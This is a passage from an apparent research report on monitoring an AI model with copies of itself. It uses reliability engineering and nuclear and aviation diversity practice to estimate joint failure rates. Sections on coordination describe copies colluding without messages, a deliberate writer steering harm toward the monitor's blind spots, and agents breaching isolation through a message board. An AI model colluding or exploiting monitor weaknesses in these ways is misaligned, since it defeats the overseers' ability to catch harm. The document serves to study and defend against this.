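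Models from 2026 still tend to get the same questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, errors correlated at 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers, so changing developer helped only a little. For two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, these correlations mean that the second is wrong on about 58% of the questions the first gets wrong if they share a developer, and about 51% if they don't. Models from the same developer are not copies, though, and the correlation for copies could be higher.

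Chen then expanded the pool to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that all of them were wrong on the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, some of which might have faulty reference answers.

The discrepancy illustrates a general difficulty with adding a third monitor. Suppose that each of three models fails on half of all demands and that each pair fails together on a quarter, as expected if their failures were independent. These rates still allow two very different possibilities for how often all three fail together.

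| Four equally likely outcomes | Each model fails | Each pair fails together | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fail; 1 and 2 fail; 1 and 3 fail; 2 and 3 fail | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only 1 fails; only 2 fails; only 3 fails; all fail | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only a joint test of all three can tell these cases apart.

The format of a test also affects how often models appear to fail together. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without giving options, all the models got the same 12.7% wrong. Far fewer questions were missed by every model in multiple-choice form, where one of many models will often guess correctly from four options. A monitor reading a code change has no options to guess from, so multiple-choice results may understate how often it will fail together with the model that wrote it.

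### Judging similar work

Some studies come closer to monitoring by having one model assess another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models, without a reference solution. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Barring models from judging themselves would not have prevented this, since the judge and the small Qwen model are different models.

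Such favouritism can arise without any preference. Kim and colleagues used a judge's own answers as the answer key and compared the resulting marks with the true ones. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Suppose a judge would also get wrong half of the questions that the writer gets wrong, and would choose the writer's wrong option in 60% of those cases. It would then approve 30% of the writer's errors without favouring the writer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 showed no self-preference as a grader, but such a grader could still approve every error that it would have made itself.

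The judge models in both studies are now old. Goel and colleagues also showed only that similarity and leniency are associated, not that similarity causes the leniency. To show that, they would need to make a judge less similar to the model it grades without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for doing so.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model may also know enough to correct an error and fail to do so because the error is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished answer, and measuring how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is the proportion of that success that disappears when the error is in the model's own answer:

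1 − (success with the error in its own answer) / (success with the error in the user's message).

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 97.4% of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and on 65.5% when the error was in its own answer, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 33%. For 14 open models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5% across three sets of problems.

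This blind spot is fairly easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89% on average, and the blind spot was small or even negative in models trained to reason at length. Tsui attributes the difference to the training examples for ordinary chat models, which contain hardly any corrections. Passing the text to another agent may also help, since the error is then presented as someone else's. Similarly, Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions more accurately in a new conversation.

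A fresh conversation does not give a model knowledge it lacks, however. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made naturally and gave them back as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 90% of the errors planted in school mathematics problems but only 6.4% of its own natural errors in mathematical reasoning. Some of that gap arose because the natural errors came from harder problems, and leaving out the two hardest sets raised the 6.4% to 12.5%.

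A monitor might notice that something is wrong without finding the right answer, so these percentages probably understate how many errors a copy could flag. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, the contrast shows that planted errors can be a misleading test, because the errors a model makes and leaves in place are disproportionately ones it does not detect.

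### From wrong answers to missed harm

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions or writing code, whereas a monitor fails when it reads a harmful action and does not object. Correlations between two models' errors on the same task could overstate the risk that a monitor will miss such an action, because checking work may require less knowledge than producing it. They could also understate the risk, because a monitor that reads the other model's explanation may be persuaded by it. Benchmarks in which two models answer separately cannot show which effect is larger.

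The difficulty of the demands differs as well. Nogueira and colleagues set aside 342 problems as too easy and 824 as too hard, a reasonable choice for comparing failures. Their results therefore describe problems on which models often fail, whereas a safety case may concern harm on 1 demand in 10,000. The degree of dependence can also change with reliability, as it did among van der Meulen's contest programs. An assessor can use the existing studies to reject independence as a default assumption, but not to choose a correlation for a particular writer and reviewer.

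Deliberate errors are even further from what these studies measure. Two copies of a model might catch nearly all of each other's slips and still both conceal the same sabotage, and models from different developers might share half of their arithmetic mistakes without sharing any harmful disposition. In Salako and Strigini's formula, benchmark errors help to estimate the covariance that comes from difficult demands, but they provide almost no information about the term for an unknown disposition.

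## When copies coordinate, and what disrupting their signals achieves

The classical models treat each demand as a draw from a profile that the environment sets. Littlewood and Miller's formula allows the two versions to differ to any degree, but it assumes that neither influences which demand comes next. For example, a fault in a reactor's shutdown software does not affect whether the plant overheats or loses pressure.

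In same-model monitoring, the environment sets the task, but the writer produces the text that the monitor must judge. This matters little when harmful outputs are accidents, because accidents occur in a fairly stable mix that testers can try to sample. But a writer that causes harm deliberately can choose which kinds of harmful output the monitor sees.

### From the average to the worst case

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the harmful outputs that the writer produces by accident. One rare kind makes up 1% of them, and the monitor misses every example of it. It misses about 4% of the rest. If a share s of the harmful outputs belongs to the rare kind, the overall miss rate is

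s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.04.

| Share of harmful outputs that are of the rare kind | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1% (accidents) | 5% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 52% |
| All | 100% |

The monitor misses accidental errors at its average rate but can miss deliberate ones at its worst-case rate. The monitor is the same in every row, so a test on accidental errors gives a 5% miss rate whichever row describes its actual use. A sample of 100 accidental errors has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, but a tester who recorded only the total would see about 50 misses and notice nothing unusual. Recording misses by kind would reveal the gap, but only if someone had thought to include that kind as a category.

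The conditional miss rate depends on how often the writer produces something harmful on each demand, and a deliberate writer can change those frequencies after the rate is measured. Without an argument about what the writer can or will do, the only safe figure is the monitor's miss rate on the kind of harmful output it misses most often, which is probably close to 1 for most monitors.

A writer can deliberately exploit only the weaknesses it recognises. Neither copy recognises a misconception they share, so the writer can exploit it only by accident. But a copy is unusually well placed to predict how another copy will react to a given text.

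If the copies collude, the prediction is unnecessary. The monitor's miss rate then depends on whether it reports what it finds, which a test of its ability to find errors doesn't measure. The copies may not need to exchange messages. If both would reach the same decision from the same facts, the monitor can infer the writer's goal from the harmful output itself.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability still applies to deliberate failures, because "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will occur. They accept one important difference from accidental failure. Once attackers find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so the time to the first successful intrusion may be a more useful measure than a long-run rate.

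Past records may not predict whether copies will collude. Littlewood and Strigini contrast vandalism by large crowds, which produces enough data for forecasting, with one-off attacks by hostile governments, where statistical extrapolation is close to impossible. A widely used model also produces a lot of data, but all its runs share the same dispositions. If the model colludes only in some circumstance that has not yet arisen, a year without collusion is almost no evidence of how it would behave in that circumstance.

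### Measures against coordination

Developers can alter or limit what passes from the writer to the monitor, such as by rewording the text or withholding the writer's comments. They can also isolate the copies from each other, with no shared files, messages or memory. To check whether the monitor reports harmful outputs, they can mix known examples in with the writer's real outputs.

Isolation is what Littlewood and Strigini call "separation", in which designers shield redundant parts from as many common causes of failure as they can. At best, separation makes failures independent, and Littlewood and Strigini would not expect it to achieve even that, because any remaining common influence makes joint failures more likely. Two copies of a model still share their training, however well a developer isolates them.

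Isolation can also fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026).

Known cases work differently, by making collusion risky. Suppose the writer produces a harmful output on 1 in 1,000 demands and the developer plants one on 1 in 100, so planted cases outnumber real ones by ten to one. If a colluding monitor cannot tell them apart, each harmful output it lets through has a 91% chance of being planted. This risk disappears if the monitor can tell them apart perfectly. A single miss proves little, since an honest monitor with a 5% miss rate will also let some planted cases through. The developer has to look for a pattern, such as misses that cluster on the most serious cases.

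### Giving identical copies different inputs

Rewording what the monitor reads is a form of data diversity. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes an early account by Knight and Paul Ammann of how this works on ordinary programs. Each fault has a failure region, the set of inputs on which it makes the program fail. Changing the input helps if the new input falls outside that region and still carries the information the program needs.

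Ammann and Knight tried this on faults from the launch interceptor programs. When a program failed, they moved each radar point a small distance in a random direction and ran the program again. The largest move was 0.1, on coordinates that ranged from −40 to 40. The table gives the chance that every retry also fails.

| Fault | One retry, points moved by 0.01 | One retry, points moved by 0.1 | Three retries, points moved by 0.1 |
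|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven faults | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth fault | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Sixth fault | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Seventh fault | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The results depended most on the fault. Larger moves helped, and so did more retries, though extra retries helped less than they would if failures were independent. For the seventh fault, three independent retries would all fail with probability 0.87³, or 0.66, but the figure in the table is 0.75. Some inputs are harder to move out of the failure region than others, so a failed retry is evidence that the next will fail too. Eckhardt and Lee gave the same kind of explanation for separate versions.

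For a monitor that reads code, a light rewording moves the input only slightly. This cannot get around a misconception, which makes the monitor fail on practically every wording of the change. Heavier rewording moves the input further but starts to destroy evidence. For example, renaming a variable called "timeout_seconds" does not affect what the program does, but it could remove the clue that someone had passed in minutes.

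Ammann and Knight's figures also assume a perfect test that detects the first failure and triggers the retry. When a monitor misses something, there is no such test to detect the miss. A developer could instead show the monitor several rewordings and block the change if any run flags it, but this would cause more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 5% of acceptable changes, three runs could block as many as 15%.

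Tandem's computers survived 82% of software-caused failures, which at first looks more encouraging. Each critical process had a backup on another processor, which took over if the first processor halted. *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995) reports 169 software failures in the operating system, of which 138, or 82%, halted only one processor.

The backup carried out the same task without triggering the fault in only 40 of those 138 cases, or 29%. In 28 it never had to repeat the task, and in 22 the processor that halted was the one running the backup. Lee and Iyer adjust the overall figure to about 75% to allow for such cases. When both members of a pair failed and the cause was clear, the same fault was responsible in 17 of 21 cases. Comparing those 17 with the 40 successes suggests that a backup facing the same fault kept running about 70% of the time,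 although many failures were never classified.

In one of the successes, a process requested memory when none was free, and a faulty routine reported that the request had succeeded. The process used the invalid address and its processor halted. The backup probably survived because its processor was less busy and had free memory. Lee and Iyer conclude that a backup gives no such protection if it merely replicates the original run. They add that a third copy might not help, because a fault that makes two copies fail may well make the third fail too.

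These faults were also passive. A faulty memory routine does not adjust to the backup's circumstances, but a model can adjust its text if it has information that the text will be reworded. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues studied data diversity as a defence against deliberate attack. They found that it can give strong guarantees only against classes of attack that the designers define in advance. In one of their examples, two variants of a program use memory addresses that never overlap. An attack that depends on inserting a complete address can therefore work on one variant at most, and the system raises an alarm when the variants behave differently. Ordinary data diversity offers only probabilistic protection, because nobody knows which inputs cause failures.

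The guarantee holds because no address is valid in both variants. Nobody has found a comparably exact property of prose or code that would distinguish a signal between two copies from an ordinary choice of words.

### What disruption removes and what it costs

Even perfect disruption removes only the part of the risk that depends on a signal. A monitor that shares the writer's disposition to approve some kind of harm can still recognise that harm in the reworded text and approve it, because the rewording has to preserve what the change does. Shared blind spots also remain. Rewording may even make an honest monitor less accurate, because the writer's comments and names often help a reader see what a change was meant to do.

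Some made-up figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a colluding model produces harmful outputs on 1% of demands and, as a monitor, lets all of them through. An honest model produces them on 0.1% of demands and misses 5%. Rewording cuts the colluding monitor's miss rate to 10% if that monitor relies on a signal, but raises the honest monitor's to 7%.

| Harmful outputs let through per million demands | 1% chance that the model colludes | 0.1% chance that the model colludes |
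|---|---|---|
| Original text | 150 | 60 |
| Reworded text, collusion needs a signal | 79 | 71 |
| Reworded text, collusion needs no signal | 169 | 80 |

With these figures, rewording reduces the expected harm only if the chance of collusion by signal is above about 1 in 450. If the copies can collude without a signal, rewording always increases the expected harm. A developer can measure how many more errors an honest monitor misses because of rewording by testing it on known errors with and without the rewording. The developer still has to use judgement to estimate the chance of collusion and how far it depends on a signal.

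Rewording also creates a practical problem. If the developer runs the original program after the monitor approves the reworded one, the monitor has approved a program that nobody is using. Running the reworded version avoids this, but then whatever did the rewording needs checking. If that was another copy of the model, the developer has added one more untrusted component.

### Teams that check less

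Copies can undermine each other's checks even when none of them intends harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to trade for savings.

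Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points, so the gap did not simply grow with capability.

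Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Among runs that matched on testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points.

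That analysis does not establish cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. They also had another Claude model identify the behaviours in the transcripts, after telling it how each run turned out. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

The results on review are directly relevant to same-model monitoring. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers reviewing each other's work, and review by the manager, but none of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety specification written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and the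 combination was the most reliable across both programming tasks.

A developer could apply this by making the monitor responsible for the safety of the whole change and letting it block the change. The developer would also need to measure the miss rate in the arrangement it plans to use, since a copy that checks carefully alone may check less as one of several reviewers. But every agent in these experiments was cooperative, and the safety lead was the same model as the rest of the team. Clearer responsibility can correct neglect, but a lead that shared a harmful disposition with the other copies would have more power to act on it.

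The experiments also show that isolating copies can make a team miss more cases. A group chat closed most of the sepsis gap for teams running Mythos Preview, raising the share of cases caught by 54 percentage points, though it did not help teams running Opus 4.6. A developer who cuts communication between copies to prevent collusion may also prevent an honest copy from warning the others.

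## What diversity requirements in safety-critical industries would ask of the monitor

The writer and the monitor are still the same model even if the writer's output is reworded, the copies are isolated or one of them is put in charge of safety. Aircraft and nuclear engineers know this problem well, because the cheapest way to back up a computer is to run the same program on a second one. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes cases in which such backups failed. On the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in 1996, the active navigation unit detected a numeric overflow and shut down, as its designers intended. The backup ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason.

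In 2020, the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had run on more than 8.7 million flights without a known failure of this kind. An AI reviewer that handles 100,000 changes a day would review more than 8.7 million changes in three months.

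### Assuming that identical copies fail together

Preckshot wrote *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, usually called NUREG/CR-6303, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1994. Under this method, analysts first divide the protection system into blocks. A block, such as a single computer, is the smallest part whose internal failures cannot credibly spread to other equipment. The analysts then assume that every copy of a block fails at once and produces the most harmful credible outputs, and they calculate whether the rest of the plant can keep the radiation dose low enough. The dose must stay within 10% of the regulatory limit for events likely to happen during the plant's life, and within the full limit for serious accidents.

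The analysts do not have to estimate the probability of the joint failure. Preckshot also rules out multiplying the blocks' failure probabilities, because blocks count as identical whenever a common-mode failure is too likely to dismiss.

An assessor could treat the Codex writer and reviewer in the same way, by assuming that the writer has produced the worst change it plausibly could and that the reviewer has approved it, then checking what else would prevent harm. If automated tests, restricted permissions or a staged release would contain the damage, the safety case hardly depends on the reviewer. Otherwise, the developer needs another safeguard, because this approach gives a copy no credit.

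The NRC's current policy allows more kinds of argument. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to accept arguments based on risk, even for plants with no diverse automatic backup. They agreed, with some edits, in 2023. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) explains how its staff should apply the resulting four points:

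1. The applicant assesses the whole facility's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
2. The applicant analyses each common-cause failure that the digital system might suffer.
3. The applicant shows that each such failure is reasonably prevented, reasonably mitigated or not significant to risk. If a failure is significant and no other measure is shown to be adequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection.
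4. The main control room has independent and diverse displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, or the applicant proposes something equally safe.

The NRC lists identical copies of software, identical requirements, and unidentified dependencies as sources of vulnerability. An applicant can rule out a common-cause failure on grounds of diversity only by meeting several conditions. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function without the others. The parts must not share resources, such as memory or power supplies, whose failure could defeat the function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Two copies of a model come from the same training run, so they fail this last condition more completely than two programs built with the same compiler.

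Testing can also rule out a failure, but only in very simple devices, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs, so no developer could test them all.

The NRC is also rewriting much of the regulation around this policy. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules, and according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, its chairman hopes to give the commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. A safety case that borrows from nuclear practice should therefore state which version of the rules it follows.

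### Diversity as an extra precaution

Other industries require developers to analyse common causes of failure but don't give them a formula for calculating the benefit of diversity. Ashmore and colleagues quote IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Its part on software requires a common-cause analysis to address independence, and requires "effective defensive measures" against any credible way of failing together. According to an annex, no algorithm for combining such measures will be correct for every application. Under this standard, the developer of a same-model monitor would have to list shared training as a credible cause of common failure, and then explain what defends against it.

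DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats diverse versions as protection added to normal quality assurance. Ashmore and colleagues cite two reasons from the standard. Developers usually can't measure how dissimilar the versions are or how much protection the dissimilarity provides, and any work they finish before the versions diverge can put the same error into all of them. Separately written programs may share little more than their requirements, but two copies of a model share all of their training because they diverge only when they receive their prompts.

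Airbus used diverse software on the A320, the first airliner with digital electrical flight controls. The aircraft has two types of flight control computer, made by different manufacturers with different processors, and any one computer can fly it. Each computer has one channel that controls the aircraft and another that monitors the first. Each of the four combinations of computer type and channel has its own software. If a computer's two channels disagree by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

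This resembles a writer and a monitor, except that Airbus used different programs for the two roles. It developed all four programs to the strictest standard then in force and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution, not as a reason to work less carefully.

By the end of 1992, A320s had flown 1.5 million hours and had once lost both computers of one type. The air conditioning had failed, and some of the computers' components could not tolerate the heat. The other type took over successfully. The incident is good evidence for using diverse equipment, but the fault was in the hardware, so it doesn't show whether diverse software helps.

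Boeing relied much less on diverse software for the 777. The aircraft has three identical flight computers, each with three "lanes" built around processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD. All nine lanes perform the same calculations, according to FlightGlobal, and the aircraft can operate indefinitely with one of them out of action. The different processors needed different compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, so a compiler error would probably affect only one lane in each computer.

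Accounts differ on whether the source code was also diverse. Ashmore and colleagues write that separate teams developed the software for each lane, but that most of the dissimilarity came from the processors and compilers. In a newsgroup post, *Ada / Boeing 777*, Garlington (1996) recalled hearing that all three lanes used the same source code. In both accounts, Boeing got most of its diversity from something other than the source code.

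Boeing's doubts came from its experience on an earlier project, the 7J7, where separate teams asked so many questions about the requirements that the answers destroyed their independence. An AI monitor from another developer could lose its independence in a similar way. Whenever the monitor and the writer disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and may then adjust the monitor's instructions or training to match. If these decisions usually favor the writer because it is the stronger model, the monitor will gradually take on the writer's mistakes.

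Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two aircraft that design diversity "cannot be relied upon" against common-mode failure. This is a fair warning against claiming a particular benefit, since neither manufacturer claimed one. But it would be too strong as a judgment of diversity itself, which greatly reduced failures in the Knight–Leveson experiment.

### Six kinds of diversity and four monitors

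Preckshot divides diversity into six kinds and ranks the differences within each by how much they help.

- **Design diversity** means solving the problem in a different way. It is strongest when the technology itself differs, as between analogue and digital circuits.
- **Equipment diversity** means using different hardware, ideally fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers.
- **Functional diversity** means doing a different job that also protects the plant, such as injecting boron instead of inserting control rods.
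- **Human diversity** means using different people. A different company counts for more than different programmers in the same company, because managers control the resources and set the culture.
- **Signal diversity** means measuring different things, such as pressure and neutron flux.
- **Software diversity** means using different programs. Different algorithms and logic help most and a different programming language helps least.

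*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010; NUREG/CR-7007) builds on this work. It helps an applicant choose a mix of differences after an assessment has shown that the plant needs diversity. It also includes a method for scoring a system's diversity, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score should not be the only justification. The six kinds are therefore more useful as a checklist than for calculating a score.

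The table applies them to four monitors that a developer might use. Here, a model's "software" is mainly its trained weights, and the "signal" is whatever the monitor reads.

| Kind of diversity | Copy | Another developer's model | Tool that reads internal activity | Assured guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None | Slight, since both are usually language models | Moderate | Strong |
| Equipment | Usually none | Possible | Slight, since it has to be connected to the model | Strong if it runs on a separate machine |
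| Functional | Some, since it reviews instead of writing | Some, for the same reason | Some, since it looks for signs of what the model is doing | Strong, since it limits what an output can do |
| Human | None | Strong | Slight if the model's developer builds it | Strong if a separate team builds it |
| Signal | Slight | Slight | Strong | Strong if it measures effects, such as network traffic |
| Software | None | Different weights, but overlapping training text | Partial | Strong, unless the model wrote it |

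A monitor that is a copy of the model it checks gets nearly all its diversity from doing a different task. Preckshot says two subsystems from one developer on similar equipment would probably need both diverse software and either functional or signal diversity to count as diverse. A copy runs the same software, so it fails this test however different its instructions are.

A nuclear example suggests caution about treating different instructions as a source of diversity. Designers of relay systems once hoped to gain protection by making one circuit act when it lost power and another when it received power, but experience showed that this helped less than they had supposed. In a digital system, adding a single "not" can produce the same difference, which made Preckshot even more suspicious of such claims. Telling a copy to find faults is a bigger change than adding a "not", and it does help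 with slips, but how much it helps has to be measured and can't be inferred from the wording of the prompt.

**Another developer's model** would probably pass Preckshot's test, which accepts different equipment from different manufacturers if the software also differs. But the checklist overrates this option. It ranks a different company as the strongest form of human diversity, while Chen found that errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same one. The two models still share much of their public training text and the developer's description of what counts as harmful, and both read what the writer put in its output.

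Preckshot warns that two suppliers can put their own labels on circuit boards from the same manufacturer. Similarly, an AI review product may run on the model it is supposed to check, or on another model trained on that model's outputs. A developer should find out whether either is true before claiming diversity.

Separate training probably helps more against a hidden harmful tendency, because a tendency that arose by chance in one company's training run is less likely to appear in another's.

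**A tool that reads internal activity** has the most distinctive signal of the three AI-based monitors because it does not rely on the model's written output, so it might reveal an intention that the output conceals. It is less promising for detecting shared blind spots. If the model mistakenly treats a library as using local time, its internal activity may show no sign of the error. The tool also depends on the monitored model for its signal, and it shares even more with that model if the part that interprets the activity is an adapted copy of it.

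In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby judged that researchers had made progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons but were still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. If they are right, a developer cannot treat a tool based on this work as an assured guard, even if its signal is distinctive.

Preckshot describes a type of failure in which an accident changes how instruments respond, so they give misleading readings just when operators need them. A tool calibrated on a model's ordinary activity could fail in the same way when the model enters a rare state. The nuclear industry's remedy is to use a different kind of signal that can also detect the event. For an AI developer, that means using the tool alongside a monitor that reads the model's outputs.

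**An assured guard** has the least in common with the model. It might be a firewall rule that blocks all outside connections, or a release system that blocks any change to the payment code without a person's approval. The guard and the model still both reflect the developer's idea of what could go wrong, so neither will handle a hazard nobody thought of. If the guard runs on the same machine as the model, it also depends on the operating system to keep them apart, and Preckshot considers that kind of separation difficult to defend.

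Having the model write the guard is a newer way to lose this diversity. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that commercial products will increasingly contain code written by language models, and identifies models that both write and test software as a particular concern. A guard that the monitored model wrote and tested could have a gap exactly where the model has a misconception. The developer should record who wrote the guard and its tests, and have people or a conventional verification tool check any part the model wrote.

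### Putting an unproven monitor in front of a proven guard

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of arranging AI components and guards. Their examples are mostly vehicles, in which one AI component builds a picture of the surroundings and another uses it to decide what to do.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| AI alone | No |
| AI and a guard that rely on the same AI-built picture | No, because the guard cannot see what the AI missed |
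| AI and a guard that each have their own AI-built picture | No, although the difference may help |
| Diverse AI components build one picture for both the AI and the guard | Weakly |
| AI and a conventionally engineered backup | Yes, but the backup may step in often and crudely |
| The last two combined | Yes, and the backup should step in less often |

In the second arrangement, a guard can be sound and still fail because it relies on what the AI perceives. Engineers may be able to prove that it will stop a car from hitting any pedestrian the AI has detected, but it can't protect one the AI missed. A monitor that relies on the writer's summary of a code change has the same weakness. Reading and running the code frees the monitor from relying on that summary, though a copy of the writer will still interpret what it sees with the same misconceptions.

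The last arrangement follows nuclear practice. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within safe bounds while it keeps running, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the plant goes outside those bounds. Only the shutdown system has to provide strong assurance.

In a car, the main AI might recognise an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A second AI system, focused on safety, could avoid the hard braking by changing lanes earlier.

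To illustrate how this affects the claims for an AI monitor, suppose the writer produces a harmful output on 1 in 1,000 demands, and an assured guard fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of those outputs.

| Monitor placed before the guard | Harmful outputs reaching the guard, per million demands | Most harm that can get through, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 |
| Misses 60% | 600 | 1 |
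| Misses 15% | 150 | 1 |

The last column doesn't change because the monitor might miss exactly the outputs that defeat the guard. The developer can claim a limit of 1 in a million without assuming anything about independence, and can use the monitor's miss rate only to predict how often the guard will have to act. Bloomfield and Rushby think assessors can validate modest confidence in independence, which is enough for this prediction because an error in it would cause expense and inconvenience without making the system less safe.

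All this depends on having a guard that covers the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. They suggest using several guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, with an assured detector to select the right one. A software developer could similarly have separate guards for database changes, network access and permissions. Some harmful changes would still fall outside all of them, leaving the monitor as the last check.

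Adelard likewise recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and looks for uses where the wider system can tolerate AI's unreliability. It mostly assumes that the model stops learning once in service, because showing that every possible later change is safe would usually be infeasible. Most AI developers, however, replace their models every few months. If the writer and the monitor are the same model, an update changes both, so all earlier measurements of the pair become out of date. With separate models, a developer can update one and compare the new pair with the old.

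### When a weaker monitor is the better choice

The main argument for a copy is that it is capable, and a more diverse monitor may be worse at the job. Preckshot recognises this problem, noting that hiring a company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but may also guarantee basic errors that a more experienced and less diverse company would avoid.

The comparison depends on how often each monitor misses this writer's harmful outputs. Suppose again that the writer produces a harmful output on 1 in 1,000 demands.

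| Monitor | Average miss rate in general tests | Miss rate on the writer's harmful outputs | Harm let through, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that shares many of the writer's failures | 5% | 60% | 600 |
| Older, weaker model | 12% | 25% | 250 |
| Copy that shares few of the writer's failures | 5% | 15% | 150 |

In both cases, the copy scores higher than the older model on general tests. On the outputs that matter, the older model is much better than the first copy but clearly worse than the second.

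The difference between the two copies could come entirely from the kinds of mistake the writer makes. Suppose a copy misses 3% of the writer's slips and 90% of the errors caused by its misconceptions, while the older model misses 25% of both. If misconceptions cause about two thirds of the harmful outputs, the copy misses 60% overall. If they cause about one in seven, it misses 15%. The older model is the better monitor when misconceptions cause more than about a quarter of the harmful outputs. Improving the writer could raise the share above that level, because training and testing may remove slips more easily than misconceptions.

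A large difference in miss rates is fairly easy to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, about 30 harmful outputs give an 80% chance of distinguishing miss rates of 60% and 25%. Distinguishing 15% from 25% takes about 250 harmful outputs. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a developer would have to examine about 250,000 to find that many.

Both monitors can be used together. If either can block a change, the pair misses no more than the better monitor alone. In the example, the older model misses a quarter of mistakes of every kind, so adding it to the first copy could cut the miss rate from 60% to as little as 15%. Using both also produces more false alarms, as repeated reviews by one model do.

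An older model from the same developer is the easiest alternative to obtain. Ashmore and colleagues accept an older version of a program as a source of diversity if the update concerned only performance, but not if it fixed a safety problem. AI developers usually change performance and safety together, so they would need to check that the older model does not bring back a weakness the new one was meant to remove. The two models may also share training data and methods, which would reduce the diversity between them.

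The comparison of miss rates also leaves out harm that has not yet appeared. Bishop describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty, and a hidden disposition is the most uncertain part of the case. Suppose the writer may have a hidden disposition that would make it act harmfully on 1% of demands. The copy, which now misses 15%, would then miss 90% of these outputs, while the older model would still miss 25%. Compared with the older model, the copy lets through 100 fewer harmful outputs per million demands if the disposition is absent, but 6,500 more if it is present. On these figures, the older model is the better choice if the chance of the disposition is above about 1 in 66.

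## Bounding the failure rate of the pair and wording the safety case claim

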